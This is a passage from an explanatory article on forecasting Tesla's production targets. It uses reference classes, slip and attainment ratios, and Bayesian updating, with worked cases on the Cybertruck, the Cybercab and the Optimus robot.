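A founder may also learn to make more cautious claims. In 2017 Musk promised 20,000 Model 3s a month within half a year of starting production. In April 2026, according to Tesla's *Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), he warned that Cybercab production would be "very slow" at first because the vehicle and its supply chain were new. A forecaster who discounts a claim by the size of the 2017 errors will be too pessimistic if the claim already allows for a slow start. But Musk still made optimistic claims, predicting on the same call that output would go "kind of exponential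 towards the end of the year".

### The procedure

1. Write a question that has only one possible answer. "Will Tesla reach 5,000 a week?" needs a deadline, a factory, and a choice between the best week and the average for a quarter. It should also specify whether vehicles count when Tesla builds them or when it delivers them.
2. Choose the reference class before calculating its results, and write down the reason. For a new design, use earlier new designs by the same company, then check against other companies. Include projects that never finished.
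3. Multiply the promised time by each slip ratio in the class, and the promised volume by each attainment ratio. Sort the answers and use the middle one as the central estimate.
4. Adjust for important differences between the new case and the class, including the chance that the company cancels the product.
5. Update when new evidence arrives, and keep the old forecast so that it can be scored.

For Tesla's scored volume targets for new vehicles, the ratio of actual to promised output ranged from 0.16 to 1.06, with a median of 0.47. Applying those ratios to a new promise of 5,000 vehicles a week gives a forecast of 800 to 5,300, with a central estimate of 2,350. If the car is already in production at another factory, the forecaster should instead use Tesla's much better record for known designs.

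The reference class already partly accounts for a vehicle's newness, so a forecaster should adjust for it only when the vehicle is more or less novel than its predecessors. The forecaster should check unproven parts separately. If the vehicle depends on a component that the company makes itself, the current output of that component limits production. Demand also limits production.

Cancellations are easy to miss because a table of slip ratios includes only projects that eventually started. Tesla's seven scored starts leave out the new Roadster, a sports car that Musk unveiled in 2017 for production in 2020. 苏 reports that Tesla showed the car again in October 2026 and now plans to start production in 2028, which makes its slip ratio at least 3.2. The table also leaves out a factory in Mexico that Tesla announced in 2023 and paused in 2024. If both are included, two of nine projects have no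 start date to score.

### Updating on new evidence

Bayes' rule combines a base rate with a new sign. Its simplest form uses odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the sign if the claim will come true ÷ chance of the sign if it will not).

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. A sign that is equally common before successes and failures has a ratio of 1 and should not change the forecast, however dramatic it looks. The figures below are illustrative judgements, not measurements.

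| Sign | Chance if the target will be met | Chance if it will be missed | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppliers hold firm orders for parts at the full rate | 80% | 40% | 2 |
| The factory has its final permit | 90% | 60% | 1.5 |
| The company removes a date or the word "volume" from its outlook | 10% | 40% | 0.25 |
| Registrations or recalls imply half the output needed by now | 5% | 50% | 0.1 |

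Tesla met five of the 15 scored targets, which gives a starting chance of one third, or odds of 0.5. If a factory then gets its final permit, the odds rise to 0.75 and the chance to 43 per cent. If the company later drops the word "volume", the odds fall to 0.19 and the chance to 16 per cent.

A permit is weak evidence because a factory can have one and still be short of parts or trained workers. Registrations and recalls are more useful because they count finished vehicles. The calculation assumes that each sign adds new information. If a shortage of battery packs both lowers registrations and leads the company to change its outlook, multiplying by both ratios counts the shortage twice.

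### A past case: the Cybertruck in 2024

A forecaster at the end of 2022 wants to estimate how many Cybertrucks Tesla will build for customers in 2024. Tesla has not published a volume target for the truck. Reuters reported in November 2022 that Musk expected "early production" in mid-2023 and that Tesla planned mass production at the end of that year.

Slip ratios were available for three new vehicles. The Model 3 had started on time, a ratio of 1.0. The Cybertruck was already a year past its original date, so its ratio had reached 1.5 and was still rising. The first hand-built Semis had a ratio of 2.4. Musk gave the mid-2023 date for the Cybertruck on 19 October 2022, 254 days before the end of June. Multiplying those 254 days by the three ratios puts the start of production at the end of June 2023, in early November 2023 or in late June 2024.

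Without a volume target, a forecaster can use Tesla's earlier production ramps instead. The table shows how many cars Tesla built or delivered in the matching months after it launched the Model S in 2012, the Model X in 2015 and the Model 3 in 2017. For a start in early November 2023, for example, the matching months for 2024 are the third to the fourteenth.

| Pace of ramp | Start in June 2023 | Start in November 2023 | Start in June 2024 |
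|---|---|---|---|
| Model S | 22,000 | 16,000 | 3,000 |
| Model X | 34,000 | 22,000 | 3,000 |
| Model 3 | 153,000 | 76,000 | 3,000 |

If all nine results are equally likely, the central estimate is 22,000. Leaving out the lowest and highest results gives a range of 3,000 to 76,000, which contains seven of the nine, or nearly 80 per cent.

Battery cell supply is a reason to leave out the highest figure. Tesla's best week of 4680 production in December 2022 yielded enough cells for about 670 trucks, a rate of 35,000 a year. Building 153,000 would have taken more than four times as many cells, even with none going to the Model Y. The unusual steel body was a reason to lower the central estimate and growing cell production was a reason to raise it, so it can stay where it is. Buyers had reserved the truck with refundable $100 deposits, which were weak evidence of demand at a price Tesla had not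 yet set. A 5 per cent chance of cancellation seems enough, because Tesla was preparing the production equipment.

Recall notices make it possible to score the forecast. Tesla recalled 27,185 Cybertrucks built from 13 November 2023 to 14 September 2024, and later recalled 46,096 built from the same start date to 27 February 2025. If Tesla's production rate was steady between the two end dates, it built about 39,000 Cybertrucks in 2024.

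| Forecast for 2024 | Trucks | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla's usual aim of 5,000 a week, over 50 weeks | 250,000 | 6.4 times too high |
| Half of that | 125,000 | 3.2 times too high |
| Earlier ramps | 22,000 | 1.8 times too low |
| Cell output of December 2022 | 35,000 | 1.1 times too low |

The result fell inside the range, but a range whose top is 25 times its bottom is fairly easy to hit. The middle start date was only nine days early, which was luck. The simple calculation from battery cells was also more accurate than the central estimate, even though cell production was about to grow. Anyone who reconstructs an old forecast knows the answer and may choose the class to fit it. Weighting all nine results equally limits that temptation but does not remove it.

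### A live case: the Cybercab

In October 2024, Musk said he was "confident" that the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, would reach volume production in 2026 (Tesla, *TSLA Q3 2024 Earnings Call*, 2024). He was aiming for at least 2 million a year, built in more than one factory, and "maybe 4 million ultimately". Fortune (2024) noted that he gave no date for the 2 million.

A year later, Musk promised to start producing the Cybercab in the second quarter of 2026 and said it would help Tesla reach 3 million cars within 24 months, according to The Driven's *Tesla’s next big bet, the Cybercab, to go into production next year* (2025). Tesla kept to the start date. Musk said on its April 2026 call that production had just begun, although Tesla still listed the line as "Pilot Production" in that quarter's update.

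Tesla's plan changed in July 2026. In April, Tesla had said the Cybercab, the Semi and a large battery product were "on schedule for volume production starting in 2026". In its July outlook, it left out the Cybercab and promised only "production" of the other two. Tesla may have left out the Cybercab simply because its production had already started, but it is harder to find a similarly innocent explanation for dropping the word "volume".

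On the earnings call, Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI software, said the company had roughly matched its manufacturing targets to the expected growth in miles its taxis drove without supervision, according to Tesla (2026). Musk added that the Cybercab's new chassis needed its own driving data before Tesla could put many of the cars on the road. PBS reported that executives would not say how many Cybercabs to expect, or how soon. From then on, forecasting production also required forecasting how fast the taxi service would grow.

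At the shareholder meeting on 3 December 2026, Musk said Tesla would sell "a few" Cybercabs that month and expected sales to scale in 2027. According to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026), he also said Tesla aimed to build one every ten seconds in the long term, but he set no date. At that pace, a production line would build about 3.2 million a year if it never stopped, or 1.4 million if it ran two eight-hour shifts a day, five days a week, for 50 weeks.

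A useful forecasting question is how many Cybercabs Tesla will build in 2027, including those it keeps. Hogan, in *'End Of The Year': Tesla Says Cybercab Customer Deliveries Will Begin Soon*, quotes Tesla's vice-president of engineering saying that every Cybercab built so far was going into the company's own fleet. Tesla's total for "Other models" covers vehicles sold to customers, so it may leave these cars out.

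The start of 2027 falls about eight months after production began. In the twelve months from the same point in each earlier model's production, Tesla delivered about 23,000 Model S and 38,000 Model X cars, and built about 188,000 Model 3s. Recall notices suggest a figure of about 39,000 for the Cybertruck. The median of the four figures is just under 40,000.

Cybercab production so far supports a low forecast, but the rapid growth of Tesla's taxi service supports a higher one. Tesla said in December that more than 1,000 Cybercabs were in Texas. If that was nearly all of them, it had built only about 30 a week since April, whereas it had built 11,688 Cybertrucks by a slightly earlier stage of that truck's production. Tesla's unsupervised taxis had driven about 380,000 miles by the July call and, according to 苏, almost 2 million by the end of September. By December the total was over 10 million,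 if Tesla was counting in the same way.

Because Tesla has tied production to this growth, small differences in the weekly rate matter a lot. The table assumes a fleet of 1,000 Cybercabs at the start of 2027 that grows at a constant rate all year.

| Growth per week | Fleet after 52 weeks | Cybercabs added in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 4,700 | 3,700 |
| 5% | 12,600 | 11,600 |
| 8% | 54,700 | 53,700 |
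| 10% | 142,000 | 141,000 |

Musk said in July that miles were growing by more than 10 per cent a week. Such growth is much easier from a small base, and Tesla could add miles by driving its existing cars more. Tesla lists capacity for just over 125,000 Cybercabs a year, and in July it said batteries and electronic components were limiting vehicle production.

Bayes' rule helps weigh this evidence. Only one of the four earlier vehicles passed 50,000 in the matching twelve months. With so few cases, a common correction adds one success and one failure, which gives two successes in six cases, or odds of 0.5. Suppose that, if Tesla is going to build 50,000 in 2027, the slow start is 0.3 times as likely as it would be otherwise, and the rapid growth in miles is twice as likely. The odds become 0.5 × 0.3 × 2 = 0.3, a chance of 23 per cent. The July change of plan gets no separate ratio because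 it helped cause the slow start.

| Cybercabs built in 2027 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Under 5,000 | 15% |
| 5,000 to 20,000 | 35% |
| 20,000 to 50,000 | 27% |
| 50,000 to 125,000 | 18% |
| Over 125,000 | 5% |

A forecast of dates needs a definition of "volume production", such as an average of 1,000 vehicles a week over a quarter. If Musk's remark about 2027 means the end of that year, the Model 3's slip ratio (1.0) gives the end of 2027, the Cybertruck's (1.9) gives the end of 2028, and the Semi's ratio for volume production (4.2) gives the middle of 2031. The Cybercab line is already running, so the middle of 2028 is a reasonable central estimate. Musk has almost certainly missed his original deadline of 2026.

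Tesla's goal of making 2 million Cybercabs a year has no deadline, so a forecaster has to supply one to make it testable. Rivian, General Motors, Ford, Volkswagen and Tesla (for the Cybertruck) each set a long-range goal for electric vehicles, and the median ratio of actual output to goal was about 0.18. With a 2030 deadline, that ratio gives a forecast of 360,000 Cybercabs that year. Allowing for a 15 per cent chance that Tesla cancels the Cybercab or keeps the fleet tiny lowers the expected figure to about 300,000. Volkswagen's ratio of 0.49, the best of the five, would give almost a million.

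Regulation could change these estimates quickly. In July a Tesla executive told an analyst that the company needed nothing more from the federal government to increase production. 苏 reported that by October the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration had made 21 requests about how Tesla had certified that the Cybercab met federal safety standards. If the agency demanded design changes, that would be a strong reason to lower the forecast. A recall covering every Cybercab would give the first good count of how many Tesla had built.

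### Optimus: a weaker reference class

Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot, is further from any product the company has made in volume. On the July call Musk said it would be Tesla's hardest product to scale, since every part was new and had no existing supply chain. In April he had called its 2026 production rate "literally impossible to predict", because the slowest of 10,000 unique items would set the pace. If each item independently had a 99.99 per cent chance of being ready on time, the chance of all 10,000 being ready would be 37 per cent.

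Production has nevertheless grown. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize*, cites a report that Tesla went from making a few dozen robots a week in the second quarter to several hundred a week in August. Managers were aiming for a line that could make more than 1,000 a week by the end of the year and about 20,000 eventually. The eventual rate matches the million a year that Tesla designed its Fremont line to make.

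The choice of what to count matters even more for robots than for cars. Tesla was using most of its robots for testing, training and data collection, and it did not plan to sell the version it was building. It could therefore reach 1,000 a week without making a product anyone wanted to buy. In December, Musk expected production at scale around the fourth quarter of 2027 and deliveries to outside customers around the end of that year, according to *特斯拉股东大会划重点* (刘, 2026).

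Three hundred Optimus robots a week is about 15,000 a year, and 1,000 a week is about 50,000. A forecast range of 5,000 to 150,000 for 2027 allows for both a stall and rapid growth. For sales to outside customers in 2027, the central estimate should be close to zero, because Tesla has promised them only for the end of the year and a delay of a few weeks would move them into 2028. Tesla's record with vehicles is a poor guide beyond 2027, because car makers know that people want cars, whereas Tesla still has to show that Optimus can do useful work reliably.

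### Early finishes and wide ranges

A fixed discount would have failed badly when Tesla did better than it promised. In August 2018, Tesla expected its first cars from Shanghai in about three years. Adding 50 per cent to that schedule would have predicted early 2023, but the factory was selling cars by the end of 2019. For 2021, the 12 per cent discount gives a forecast of 659,000 deliveries, but Tesla delivered 936,222 cars.

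A range based only on Tesla's past results would also have missed both cases. By August 2018 Tesla had launched the Model S and Model X late and the Model 3 on time, so its record included no early start. But with only three past launches, there was a one-in-four chance that the next would do better against its schedule than all of them. A forecaster who allowed for that would have been surprised by Shanghai's early start but not proved wrong. The January 2019 plan, with a smaller first phase and a much earlier date, was a reason to shift the whole range earlier, and the trial cars built that October were a stronger reason.

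The same correction applies to 2021. Tesla's deliveries in 2014, 2015, 2016, 2019 and 2020 were between 0.90 and 1.02 times its guidance. Multiplying its 2021 target by these ratios gives a range of 674,000 to 764,000. With five past cases, the chance of a result above that range was one in six. Tesla's wording was a reason to put the chance higher, since the company had promised growth of more than 50 per cent, which set a minimum but no upper limit, and had said that 2021 would probably be one of the faster years.

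A forecast of anywhere between zero and a million cars is always right, but it is too wide to be useful. About one result in five should fall outside an 80 per cent range, so a forecaster whose ranges contain every result for years is making them too wide.
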